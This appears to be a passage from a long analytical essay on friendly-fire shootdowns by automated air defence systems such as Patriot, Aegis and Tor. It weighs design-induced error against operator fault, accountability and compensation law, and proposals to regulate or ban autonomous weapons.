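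The report does not mention fratricide or false tracks, which were central to both shootdowns. It also does not warn against automatic mode. Hawley wrote that many of the keystrokes in semi-automatic mode "would better be left to the machine," and that air defense allowed too little time to do without automation. He said expert software might let the Army train operators for much less time. He added that skilled people at higher command posts would then have to make the complex decisions, but the order that launched the missile at the F/A-18 came from such a post.

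One of his suggestions might have helped in 2003. He proposed that operators identify some tracks almost by hand and then let the machine engage them. This would have put a person at the step where the shootdowns began. He wanted to test ideas like this in a simulator, but the contract ran out of money before the experiments began.

The 1994 report therefore supports a narrower claim than the warrant officer's. By then Hawley had publicly identified several weaknesses investigators later found, but not the mistake of trusting a false missile label. The 1992 paper may have covered that mistake too, since it had a different purpose and he says he was arguing against automatic mode at the time.

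Hawley writes that researchers are very good at predicting the kinds of errors a system will produce, but very weak at predicting their "timing and number". He adds that they are better at advising designers once a prototype exists. This is reasonable, but it makes the predictions hard to refute. Patriot crews shot down no friendly aircraft in the 1991 war, and if they had shot down none in 2003 either, Hawley could still have said that an accident would happen eventually.

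A prediction about rates would be easier to test. For instance, researchers could predict that crews trained by rote will accept more false tracks in a simulator than crews trained to question tracks, and an experiment could disprove this within a week. Researchers should also publish their warnings about every system they study, so that others can count how many were not followed by an accident.

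### Patriot and the Vincennes

Neither of the two best-known cases passes all four tests:

| Test | Patriot, 2003 | Vincennes, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Unknown, since other crews may have rejected hundreds of false tracks | Unknown, since no comparable crew faced the same situation |
| Recurrence | Yes, in operational tests before and after the war | Little sign of it, since ships in the area seldom challenged airliners |
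| Prediction | In part | An inspection could have found the IFF fault, but there is no sign that one did |
| Redesign | Unclear, since the Army changed several things at once | Later Navy experiments with displays bear on this |

The Patriot record supports the explanation because different crews made the same kind of mistake years apart. Hawley reported in 2017 that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred when the Army tested new software, particularly when a test departed from its script and presented crews with something they had not trained for. Hawley gives no rate, but the recurrence is hard to blame on a few careless individuals.

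For the Vincennes, the case for individual fault is stronger, because the correct altitude was on the consoles.

### Flight 752

On January 8, 2020, an Iranian air defense unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after takeoff, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. According to the final report of Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board, published in March 2021, the crew had moved its mobile launcher and failed to realign it, so every direction on the display was off by 107 degrees. The airliner was approaching from the airport, to the southeast, but appeared to be coming from the southwest. The operator tried to report the target to a coordination center, but the message did not get through. The rules forbade him to fire without permission in that situation,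 but he fired anyway.

The misalignment has features of a design-induced error. The display looked normal, so the operator could not tell from it that the directions were wrong, and another operator would have seen the same display. To apply the recurrence test, an inquiry would need to know how often other crews had failed to realign the same type of launcher, and whether anything on the console warned them.

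Individual fault explains more about the decision to fire. The rule existed for this kind of breakdown in communications, and the operator could have obeyed it by not firing. In Reason's flowchart, breaking a rule may be the system's fault if the rule was unworkable, and an operator who thought a cruise missile was seconds away might say this rule was unworkable. But the armed forces had already decided who should bear the risk of holding fire. The authorities had also left the airspace open to airliners while air defence crews were expecting an attack, which was neither the operator's decision nor a flaw in his equipment.

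All of this depends on an account by the state whose forces fired the missiles. If that account is wrong about the launcher's misalignment, most of the case for a design-induced error fails.

### The Gettysburg

On December 22, 2024, the USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser like the Vincennes, fired at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two people in the first jet ejected and survived. The second missile missed by one or two plane lengths. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the Navy's investigation, the cruiser's crew had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing such missiles at American ships.

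The ship's IFF had failed intermittently in several ways, and the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. Link 16, the data network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had also deteriorated. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that it was down for about three hours that evening. A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew had to reduce the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the launches. Some of the crew believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The system showed the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly."

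The cruiser ran air defense for the whole group of ships, but it had operated with them on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes. A member of the group's staff told investigators that their joint training had lasted two days, with no time to repeat anything. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, admitted that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up.

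Investigators nevertheless faulted the captain, Justin Hodges, whom the Navy removed a month later. They concluded that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, and that he could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and crew. They also found that he had little situation awareness and that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him.

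A captain cannot take in all the available information during an attack, and the substitution test requires only that he notice what a comparable officer would have noticed. The criticism of Hodges's preparation is harder to dismiss. If he knew that his IFF was unreliable and did not make sure the watch knew too, he was at fault well before the jets appeared. If his subordinates had not told him, more of the blame belongs to them and to the way the ship reported faults.

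The Navy may already have the evidence to compare the Gettysburg's crew with others that had the same IFF fault. An officer told reporters that more than 30 warships had taken part in the fighting and that the IFF problem was "across the board," not confined to cruisers. If many of those crews had the same fault and still recognized friendly aircraft, the software alone did not make the mistake likely. To find out whether they did, the Navy would have to count near misses as well as shootdowns. Those crews may also have had more practice with their carriers, which would suggest that the Gettysburg's lack of training contributed. The cruiser's two launches should count as one case when judging whether the error recurs, because the same crew made both mistakes within about a minute.

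Some of the equipment faults were malfunctions. An IFF system that fails to display a friendly aircraft's reply is not working as its designers specified. The design explanation covers the circumstances around the malfunction, including the watchstanders' ignorance of it and the lack of joint training. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to poor integrated training, weak backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group. It doesn't mention the IFF or Link 16, although the Navy has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting faults in Aegis. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives, so if such shootdowns stop, it will be hard to tell whether the software fixes or the training stopped them.

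Individual fault explains more about what happened after the first launch. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us," which the officer supervising the battle watch could understand without a display, but he did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. A quicker order could not have saved the first jet, though it might have stopped the second missile. TWZ reports that people on the cruiser ignored calls to cease fire or did not hear them, and ignoring a call should be judged differently from not hearing it.

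### Kuwait and Hormuz, 2026

On March 2, 2026, during the American war against Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. The first official statement, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" without naming the weapon. Many people assumed it was Patriot. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* called this the general consensus and argued that safeguards should have prevented the mistake, but acknowledged a report that blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet.

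*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, also cites sources who suspected a fighter. If they are right, a pilot probably fired the missiles, and the Patriot's software had nothing to do with it. The case illustrates the critics' objection, because a commentator could draw a lesson about automation before anyone had established what kind of weapon was involved. Design might still explain a fighter pilot's error, as it partly did for the F-15 pilots who shot down two Black Hawks in 1994, but the explanation would concern radio procedures, IFF and aircraft recognition training.

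Even less is known about an American F-16 that crashed near the Strait of Hormuz that December. Raw Story's *US fighter jet crash takes humiliating turn* (2026), citing another outlet, says that early findings pointed to friendly fire. Before applying any of the four tests to either case, investigators would have to establish who fired, with what weapon, and what the shooter could see.

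## Who answers when the design is to blame

After investigators establish who fired and why, someone must then decide whether to punish anyone and who should pay. Armed forces have made very different decisions in similar cases, and the quality of the weapon's design has seldom had much influence on them.

### After the Vincennes

The Navy did not discipline anyone aboard the Vincennes. General Crist's letter of censure to Scott Lustig, the captain's adviser on air threats, was "non-punitive," meaning that it was intended as private instruction and would stay out of his record. Admiral Crowe, in his comments on the US Department of Defense investigation, advised dropping the letter because he did not consider Lustig culpable and because no letter about this accident could stay private. Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci withdrew it. He told reporters that the crew's mistakes had been neither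 critical nor due to "culpability or negligence," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

Captain Rogers received the Legion of Merit in May 1989, as he gave up command. The Los Angeles Times' *Rogers Steps Down as Vincennes Skipper* reports that the accompanying letter praised his "tactical skills and calm direction" against the Iranian gunboats and did not mention the airliner. Lustig received two commendation medals, according to a 1990 Washington Post article reprinted in The Lockerbie Case's *"Exceptionally meritorious conduct" by USS Vincennes officers* (2015). Navy officials told the Post that the awards were for the officers' entire tours, but Lustig's second medal was for "heroic achievement" in the gun battle that morning.

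Crowe cleared the crew of the Vincennes because, he argued, Rogers had acted reasonably on what he knew, and Iran bore the main responsibility for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight its own boats had started. He also asked for more "human engineering" of the displays, but as a future improvement rather than a reason to clear the crew. The case therefore doesn't support the criticism that blaming the system excuses the people involved.

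Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in May 1989. The United States objected to the court's jurisdiction, but the two governments settled in February 1996, before the court ruled. Under the court's *Settlement Agreement*, the United States paid $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims, or about $249,000 per victim. US officials told The Spokesman-Review that the other $70 million concerned banking claims and denied an Iranian report that $30 million of it was for the aircraft. The agreement records "deep regret" but contains no admission of liability, and it cannot be used as a legal precedent.

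From the start, the American government planned to pay without accepting blame. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements with Foreign Countries* (1989) described the payments as *ex gratia*, meaning voluntary, and made "for humanitarian reasons." The Defense Department's claims laws did not cover combat, so the opinion proposed using the Judgment Fund, a general appropriation for settling lawsuits against the government.

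Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003. After the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18 that year, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, but Hawley does not record whether he received it.

### Sixteen punishments for Kunduz

On October 3, 2015, an American AC-130 gunship destroyed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had meant to hit a building about 400 meters away. No automated weapon chose the hospital, but the case is a useful comparison because the military's explanation was so systemic. In *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016), U.S. Central Command blamed "human errors, compounded by process and equipment failures," as well as fatigue and the pace of operations.

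The gunship had taken off 69 minutes early to answer an emergency call, according to U.S. Central Command (2015). It then left its course to avoid hostile fire, and afterward its targeting system pointed to the wrong place. At a briefing that November, General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, said the coordinates had led the crew to an open field and the crew had picked the nearest large building.

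The military punished people despite this explanation. Investigators identified sixteen service members, including a general, whose conduct might warrant discipline. Their commanders removed some from their posts and reprimanded, counseled or retrained others. A reprimand can end a career (Stars and Stripes, *16 military personnel punished for deadly hospital airstrike in Afghanistan*, 2016), but it is not a criminal penalty.

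Campbell concluded that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but he did not conclude that they had committed a war crime. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) reports that General Joseph Votel, who by then led Central Command, said the lack of intent took the attack "out of the realm" of war crimes. John Sifton of Human Rights Watch called the claim that a war crime requires intent "flatly wrong," according to Courthouse News.

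Sifton has a point, because the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustifiable risk, could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Carelessness would not have been enough, so a prosecutor would have had to show that the crew or its commanders realized they might be attacking the wrong building. American military law also punishes negligent dereliction of duty, which requires no such awareness. To prove negligence, a prosecutor would have had to ask what a competent crew would have done with the same faulty location, which is also how an inquiry tests for operator fault.

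Noema reported that Doctors Without Borders called the punishments "out of proportion" to the destruction and doubted that they would deter anyone. The Pentagon paid between $3,000 and $6,000 to each of about 170 people affected. WGBH's *16 U.S. service members disciplined in mistaken airstrikes on Afghan hospital* (2016) quotes a nurse who had lost an eye and an arm and called his payment "insulting." The average payment for an Iranian killed on Flight 655 was 40 to 80 times as large. The difference probably arose because Iran had taken the United States to court, while Afghanistan's government depended on American troops, and had little to do with who was more at fault.

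### When everyone contributed

Critics say design explanations spread responsibility among so many people that nobody has to answer for an accident. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result.

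The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found eight contributory factors. Different people handled the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the training, the late communications equipment and the broken transponder. Each could truthfully have said that the accident would probably not have happened without the others' mistakes, and some may have done their own jobs reasonably well. An inquiry could examine everyone who contributed to the two airmen's deaths and find nobody who did anything bad enough to punish.

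Organizations may find it convenient to blame the design. A service that blames its processes can promise to improve them without naming the officer who approved them. If it also pays no compensation, it faces almost no consequences. Operators may also become less careful if they expect the next inquiry to blame their console.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) that computers make the problem worse. Besides many hands, she named three barriers to accountability. People treat software bugs as inevitable, so nobody has to answer for them. They use the computer as a scapegoat. Companies claim ownership of their software but disclaim liability for what it does. The Army's explanation for the deaths at Dhahran, "an inexact computer software calculation," omits the people who had left a correction unfinished and those who had presumed that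 nobody would run a battery for so long.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined a weapon so autonomous that neither its programmers nor its commander could predict or control whom it attacked. He argued that blaming either of them would be unfair and that punishing a machine makes no sense, so nobody could justly be held responsible for a war crime the weapon committed. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and Sparrow thought it made using such weapons unethical.

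Patriot did not create this kind of responsibility gap. Its rules were fixed, and the Army knew from its tests that those rules sometimes misclassified aircraft. Someone decided to field the system anyway, and someone left the warning out of the manuals. Those people could have foreseen the danger, even if nobody could have predicted which aircraft would be hit.

Thompson did not think that everyone is excused when many people contribute to a harm. He wanted to judge officials by their own contributions, and to accept ignorance as an excuse only if it was not negligent. Blaming one person more does not require blaming another less. If an instructor knew that Patriot could mistake a jet for a missile and did not tell his students, a contractor's carelessness would not make the instructor less at fault.

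Some design explanations therefore do dilute responsibility. An inquiry that stops at "the organization" or "the training" leaves out the individuals responsible. The Army Research Laboratory's study of Patriot came close to this, since it blamed designers, trainers and commanders as groups. To avoid dilution, an inquiry would have to identify the decision that made the error likely, who made that decision and what that person knew at the time.

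### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worried about the opposite problem. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. An operator who acts as a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers, because the blame falls on a person who had little control over what happened.

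A prosecution in Arizona closely fits her description. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking away. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was supposed to watch for rare failures, a task people do badly. She may also have been careless, since prosecutors alleged that she had been watching a television show on her phone.

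The military cases fit the idea of a moral crumple zone less neatly. The Patriot tactical director, for whom a reprimand was recommended, is a good example, because he had only seconds to stop a missile he had not meant to launch. The Vincennes is a counterexample, since the people closest to the decision got medals. At Kunduz, the punishments reached as high as a general. In 2023, an Iranian military court convicted ten members of the armed forces over the downing of Flight 752 and gave the longest sentence to the commander of the missile launcher. Many of the victims' families rejected the trial because they wanted more senior officials held accountable.

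An operator's responsibility depends on how much he could control. The tactical director had very little time to correct his mistake, but the officer on the Gettysburg who heard "Stop shooting at us" had almost five minutes to order a cease-fire. An inquiry can excuse the director without excusing the officer, even though both were supervising complex automation.

Elish and the critics of systemic explanations worry about opposite mistakes, but both could complain that the public record shows no penalty in any of these military cases for anyone who designed the weapon, wrote its training program or approved its purchase.

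### Explaining, blaming and paying

Much of the argument comes from using "responsible" for several different things. A design explanation affects each of them differently:

| Kind of responsibility | What it depends on | What a design explanation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal explanation | What made the mistake likely | It supplies the explanation |
| Moral blame | Whether someone could and should have acted better | It reduces the crew's blame and may increase that of designers, trainers or commanders |
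| Criminal guilt | A forbidden act, usually with a guilty state of mind | It weakens a charge of negligence against the crew, but rarely makes anyone else guilty |
| Civil liability | Harm, and usually a breach of duty | It can point to the maker or the state, if a court will hear the claim |
| Duty to account | Holding the post | Nothing |

The duty to account is a duty to explain one's decisions to people who can question them and impose consequences. An officer can have this duty without being to blame, so clearing a crew should not end the questions. Rogers could have acted reasonably on the information he had and still had to explain publicly why he had put an inexperienced officer in charge of coordinating the ship's air defense.

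Criminal law is the hardest to apply to a design decision. A display designer does not intend to kill anyone, works years before the accident and usually has superiors who approved the work. Even people much closer to the shooting are hard to convict. After American fighters shot down two Black Hawk helicopters in 1994, the Air Force charged one of the pilots with negligent homicide but dropped the charges. It court-martialed one officer from the radar plane, and the jury acquitted him.

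### Just culture

Safety researchers have tried to set rules for when blame is fair. Reason proposed what he called a just culture, which punishes the few reckless or malicious acts and protects people who report honest mistakes. In *Engineering a Safety Culture* he estimated that perhaps 90 percent of unsafe acts deserve no blame, though he based this on experience rather than a count. He rejected a 1978 ruling by the English judge Lord Denning that a single failure can justify dismissal in some jobs requiring a very high degree of skill. Reason replied that everyone makes mistakes, so this standard would eventually get every pilot dismissed.

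British Airways adopted rules of this kind, and its crews filed more than three times as many safety reports in 1995 as in 1990. Reports of severe or high-risk events fell by two-thirds between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995. The drop is encouraging, but the airline also made other changes, and staff assigned the risk ratings. Reason also described a Swedish study in which a reporting scheme produced more suggestions from workers but no significant fall in accidents.

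Just culture offers little help after a shootdown. The American program on which many such schemes are modeled gives pilots immunity only for inadvertent violations, and excludes accidents and crimes. Just culture would be more useful for near misses. Patriot crews reportedly saw hundreds of false tracks in 2003. If they could have reported without fear of punishment that they had nearly fired at one, or explained why they didn't fire, researchers might now know whether most crews would have made the same mistake as the two that shot down aircraft.

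Reason also wanted the people who collect reports to be separate from those who impose discipline. The Kunduz investigation did not keep these roles separate. Campbell, who was responsible for the forces under investigation, brought in three generals from outside Afghanistan to investigate, but he ordered and approved the investigation and decided most of the punishments himself.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, thinks rules like Reason's hide the main problem. In *Just Culture* (2007), he argued that nothing in the conduct itself clearly separates acceptable from unacceptable, so what matters is who gets to draw the line. Lustig's letter illustrates this, since a general thought Lustig deserved censure, but an admiral with the same report disagreed.

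In later work, Dekker proposed asking who was hurt, what they need and who is obliged to provide it. Asking these questions would have brought the Kunduz nurse into the process instead of leaving him with a payment he found insulting. But Dekker's approach works best when the people who caused the harm and those who suffered it can meet and have some reason to trust each other, and families in Tehran had little chance of that in 1988.

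### Paying without finding fault

Under international law, a state answers for what its armed forces do, so an injured state does not have to show which sailor misread which display. It usually does have to show that the attack broke a rule, and lawyers disagree about whether an attack made through an honest and reasonable mistake does so. A design explanation could therefore hurt the victims' case, because if the displays would have misled any competent crew, the attack may have been a reasonable mistake and so perhaps not a violation. The victims' government would then have to argue that the attacking state broke the law earlier, by sending a crew to an area with crowded airspace with equipment that was likely to mislead them.

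The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed closing this gap with "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), she argued that autonomous weapons could cause serious violations of the law of war that no one intended, and that the state using them should be liable. *War Torts* (2022) extended the idea to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks.

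This would help victims a great deal. The families of Flight 655 would not have had to wait almost eight years for compensation, and the Kunduz nurse would have had a claim to payment rather than a gift. Families would be paid without anyone having to settle whether the crew, the machine or the design was at fault. Rich states already pay for civilian deaths, which weakens the objection that they might come to treat those deaths as a routine expense. The amounts at Kunduz were small because the victims could not demand more.

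It is less clear that war torts would improve weapons. The Los Angeles Times put the cost of the Vincennes's Aegis system at $570 million, so the payment to the Iranian families was about 11 percent of that. If the money comes from the Judgment Fund, the Navy's budget does not shrink. A government would have to charge the payments to the service that bought the weapon to give its buyers a reason to demand better displays.

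A state that must pay compensation regardless of how an accident happened also has less reason to investigate the cause. Nissenbaum wanted to keep compensation separate from accountability so that paying victims would not replace explaining what happened. Crootof's war torts scheme would also not cover Lieutenant White or the Tornado's crew, because it is for civilians.

### What the courts will not hear

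In the United States, the law largely protects weapons makers from liability for bad designs. The leading case, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, concerned a Marine helicopter copilot who drowned after a crash. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water. In June 1988, six days before the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the Supreme Court ruled that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government about any dangers that only the contractor knew of.

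This defense is strongest when the design explains an accident better than a malfunction does. A contractor can lose the protection if its part fails to meet the specification, but keeps it if it builds a confusing display exactly as ordered. The court reasoned that the government chooses the design, and that contractors would otherwise raise their prices to cover lawsuits over its choices. But the government is usually immune too, so injured people may have nobody to sue.

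Families of people killed on Flight 655 sued both the government and companies that had helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims against the government because the law bars suits over wartime combat, and it extended the same protection to the companies. It reasoned that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people they direct force at. The court applied this reasoning, which makes sense for an enemy pilot, to passengers whose plane the crew had mistaken for an enemy aircraft.

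Secrecy can end a lawsuit before a court examines the design. In 1987, Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. Relatives sued General Dynamics over the ship's Phalanx gun, an automated weapon meant to shoot down incoming missiles. Two federal appeals courts upheld the dismissal of their suits because a trial would have exposed state secrets.

The same secrecy limits what the public can learn from official inquiries. The Pentagon released a 53-page unclassified report on the Vincennes. The Kunduz investigation included more than 3,000 pages of documentary evidence, much of it classified, and the released version omitted the names of everyone punished. Doctors Without Borders repeatedly asked for an independent investigation and did not get one. Even under classification rules, a government could allow one by giving an inspector outside the chain of command clearance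 to read the files and authority to publish who approved what.

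## What follows for a ban on autonomous weapons

Courts rarely examine a weapon's design after an accident, so safer designs depend mainly on rules that apply beforehand. Governments have been discussing such rules for autonomous weapons at United Nations meetings in Geneva since 2014. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes these as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. A Patriot in automatic mode comes close to that description. Its mistaken shootdowns can support a ban, but also keeping the weapons legal and improving their displays and operator training.

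### Fixing the design instead

The case for regulating interfaces instead of banning weapons has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The design of equipment, tasks and training causes the fatal errors.
2. Designers and trainers can correct it.
3. Governments should therefore make them correct it, and do not need to ban the weapons.

Someone can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion. Aviation authorities ground an aircraft with a dangerous fault until the manufacturer fixes it, and governments could treat weapons the same way. To rule out a ban, its opponents also have to show that correction would make the errors rare enough to accept, and that there is no other good reason for a ban.

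Even a large improvement might not be enough. Suppose again that a classifier mislabels one in 1,000 of the 41,000 coalition flights over Iraq in 2003, and that crews accept 8 percent of the false labels. They would shoot down about three friendly aircraft. A redesign that cut the acceptance rate to 1 percent would prevent most of those losses, but would still leave a 34 percent chance of losing at least one aircraft. To lower that chance to about 4 percent, engineers would also have to cut the number of false labels tenfold.

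It is also unclear what correcting the design would involve. Engineers can replace a screen that leaves out altitude. But the designers of an automatic weapon also give its operator the job of watching for a rare mistake and stopping it within seconds. If nobody can do that job well, the only correction is to eliminate it, which may mean giving up the automatic mode. Someone who accepts the design explanation can therefore come to support a ban.

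### The dangerous middle ground

Hawley called reliable human supervision of a complex automated system, in many respects, "an unreasonable performance expectation." In his view, current systems sit on a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and full, reliable automation. They still need a person to step in at critical points, when someone who has only been watching is least prepared. Hawley expected this to last for the foreseeable future, and he considered accidents like the Patriot shootdowns "normal accidents" in Perrow's sense.

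The alternatives to human-supervised automation are a return to manual control, which is workable against aircraft but too slow against ballistic missiles, and automation so reliable that it needs no supervisor. Hawley's evidence can therefore support removing people altogether, the outcome that supporters of a ban most want to prevent. He wrote in 2017 that the technology was "not yet that good." Software has improved since then, but a commander cannot predict from better average performance how a system will handle a situation that nobody tested.

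Hawley asked for "prudent use" of automation instead of choosing either option. He did not oppose highly automated air defense, because an enemy may launch so many ballistic missiles at once that operators who had to approve each interception could not keep up. Operators who distrusted the machine and kept interfering could fail too. He wanted crews to accept that the system makes mistakes and to learn from experience when to trust it, and he wanted instructors to train them on hard cases. He also wanted the military to change how it develops such systems. He thought these measures would make automation safer, but did not claim that they would make supervision reliable.

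The Army made only modest changes to training after 2003, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests. The tests are good evidence that modest changes fail, but nobody has found out what a thorough correction would achieve.

### Control in name only

Bode and Watts argue that people have already lost meaningful control of some weapons. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and it became a focus of the Geneva debate even though governments disagree about what it requires. Most of that debate concerned future weapons. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots suggested that two existing air defense systems, the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, seemed to be under such control because they operated within tight limits, fired at munitions instead of people, and let a person override them. Bode and Watts wanted to see whether this was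 true in practice.

They cataloged 28 air defense systems that at least 60 states have used. Eleven are close-in weapons, a last line of defense for ships and bases. Another 11 defend a wider area, and six mainly intercept ballistic missiles. The details are in Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, which describes each system's history, upgrades and automated functions. Where they could, they also recorded two rough indicators of human control. One was the time the system needs in automatic mode to go from detecting a target to engaging it, and the other was how many targets it can handle at once. Their publications give these figures for four of the systems:

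| System | Type | Response time | Targets at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goalkeeper | Naval gun | 5–6 seconds | Tracks 30 |
| Crotale NG | Short-range missile | 6 seconds | Tracks 8 |
| Tor-M1 | Short-range missile | 8 seconds | No figure given |
| S-400 | Long-range missile | 9–10 seconds | Engages 36 |

Bode and Watts ask how anyone could deliberate about an attack, and if necessary stop it, in about six seconds. But a response time measures how fast the machine can fire, and the crew may have much longer. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 meters per second crosses the Goalkeeper's two-kilometer range in less than seven seconds, so a Goalkeeper crew has almost no time. The same missile needs 40 seconds to cross the Crotale's 12-kilometer range, so a Crotale crew might be able to look again before firing. The figures also come partly from manufacturers, who have an interest in making their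 systems sound fast. Bode and Watts acknowledge that their sources may exaggerate, and that secret rules of engagement may keep crews from using a system's automatic functions.

They also argue that the difference between approving a shot and vetoing one nearly disappears at such speeds. They therefore describe a person who approves targets chosen by the computer as "on the loop", although most people would say "in the loop". They are right that neither task leaves time for thought, but the difference still matters if the operator freezes, because a weapon that needs approval won't fire.

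Bode and Watts's case studies cover five shootdowns by four systems. Four of these were the two by Patriot, the one by the Vincennes, and the downing of Flight 752. The fifth was Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Russian-made Buk missile shot down over eastern Ukraine on July 17, 2014, killing all 298 people on board. A Buk battery normally has a command vehicle and a large search radar as well as its launchers, but this launcher was apparently operating alone in a field, in territory held by pro-Russian separatists. Its crew probably had no link to civilian air traffic control and may have taken the airliner for a Ukrainian military transport.

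Flight 17 is weak evidence about automation. Bode and Watts concede that nobody knows how much control the crew had, and someone had sent the launcher out alone, without much of the equipment that could have prevented the mistake. Automation may also have had little to do with Flight 752. Iranian officials said the crew mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, but Bode and Watts think the two fly so differently that the Tor's computer would not have confused them. They infer that the crew was probably operating the launcher manually. Patriot is their best case, because its computer made the false identification and the crews had learned to trust it.

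Bode and Watts concluded that human control had become "meaningless" in two senses. In some attacks, operators cannot deliberate because the system is too fast and too complex. Control has also become less meaningful over time as each upgrade automated another task. The operator's job has become both minimal and "impossibly complex." Bode and Watts worry that governments have accepted this arrangement as normal without debating it. If so, a treaty requiring meaningful human control might only approve what air defense crews already do.

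The evidence supports the first of these conclusions better than the second. Bode and Watts show that human control was sometimes only nominal, but they chose well-documented disasters, so they cannot show how often this happens. They cite estimates that 89 states operate air defense systems and that there are about 2,000 naval close-in weapons alone. Determining whether control has declined would require comparing crews' performance before and after the upgrades.

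They recommend that governments disclose how crews actually use these weapons, and that researchers study other weapons, such as counter-drone systems. They also want a treaty to set three conditions for human control. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses. They must also understand the situation around them and be able to question the machine's choices, for instance by checking them against other sources. Operators should also be able to abort an attack.

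The Patriot crews of 2003 met none of the three conditions. The Army had left the known misclassifications out of the crews' manuals, the crew that shot down the Tornado could not see the wider airspace, and both crews had learned to trust the computer. Better manuals and data links could have fixed the first two failures. The third is harder to fix, because an operator willing to question the computer still needs time to do so.

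### Three conclusions from the same evidence

People who accept that design caused these errors can still disagree about what the law should do:

| Proposal | Effect on Patriot's automatic mode |
|---|---|
| Regulate interfaces and training | It stays, with better displays and better-prepared crews |
| Prohibit weapons that people cannot supervise | It goes, unless crews can show that they control it |
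| Prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest | It probably stays, with limits on where and when crews may use it |

The case for regulating autonomous weapons without banning them rests on what the weapons protect. The Patriots that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 also defended troops against nine ballistic missiles, which crews could not have done by hand. American officials have argued in Geneva that existing law covers autonomous weapons, and that automation can spare civilians by making attacks more accurate. People also mistake friendly aircraft for enemies without automation, as the F-15 pilots did when they shot down two Black Hawks.

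The case for prohibiting weapons that people cannot supervise is that requiring supervision would not make it possible. If a treaty only requires an operator, armies will provide one, and that person will take the blame when the machine errs. Bode and Watts come closest to this position, since they consider their three conditions "hard boundaries" on development. They hope the conditions would also make operators' jobs manageable. But taken literally, the conditions would rule out the automatic mode of a gun like the Goalkeeper, because no crew can question its choices in six seconds.

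The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts all others, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Since 2021 the ICRC has suggested limiting what the restricted weapons may attack, where, for how long and on what scale. It would also require that people be able to supervise them effectively and switch them off in time.

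Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, calls for prohibiting certain systems and regulating others. These main campaign groups are not asking for a ban on every weapon that can choose a target, though people often describe them as wanting to ban "killer robots."

In a paper published in August, the ICRC (2026) urges governments to ban autonomous weapons before their use becomes widespread, as they did with blinding lasers, because the risks will be harder to contain later. The laser ban is a good precedent for weapons that target people, if few armies rely on them yet, but a poor one for air defense, where navies have used automatic guns since about 1980.

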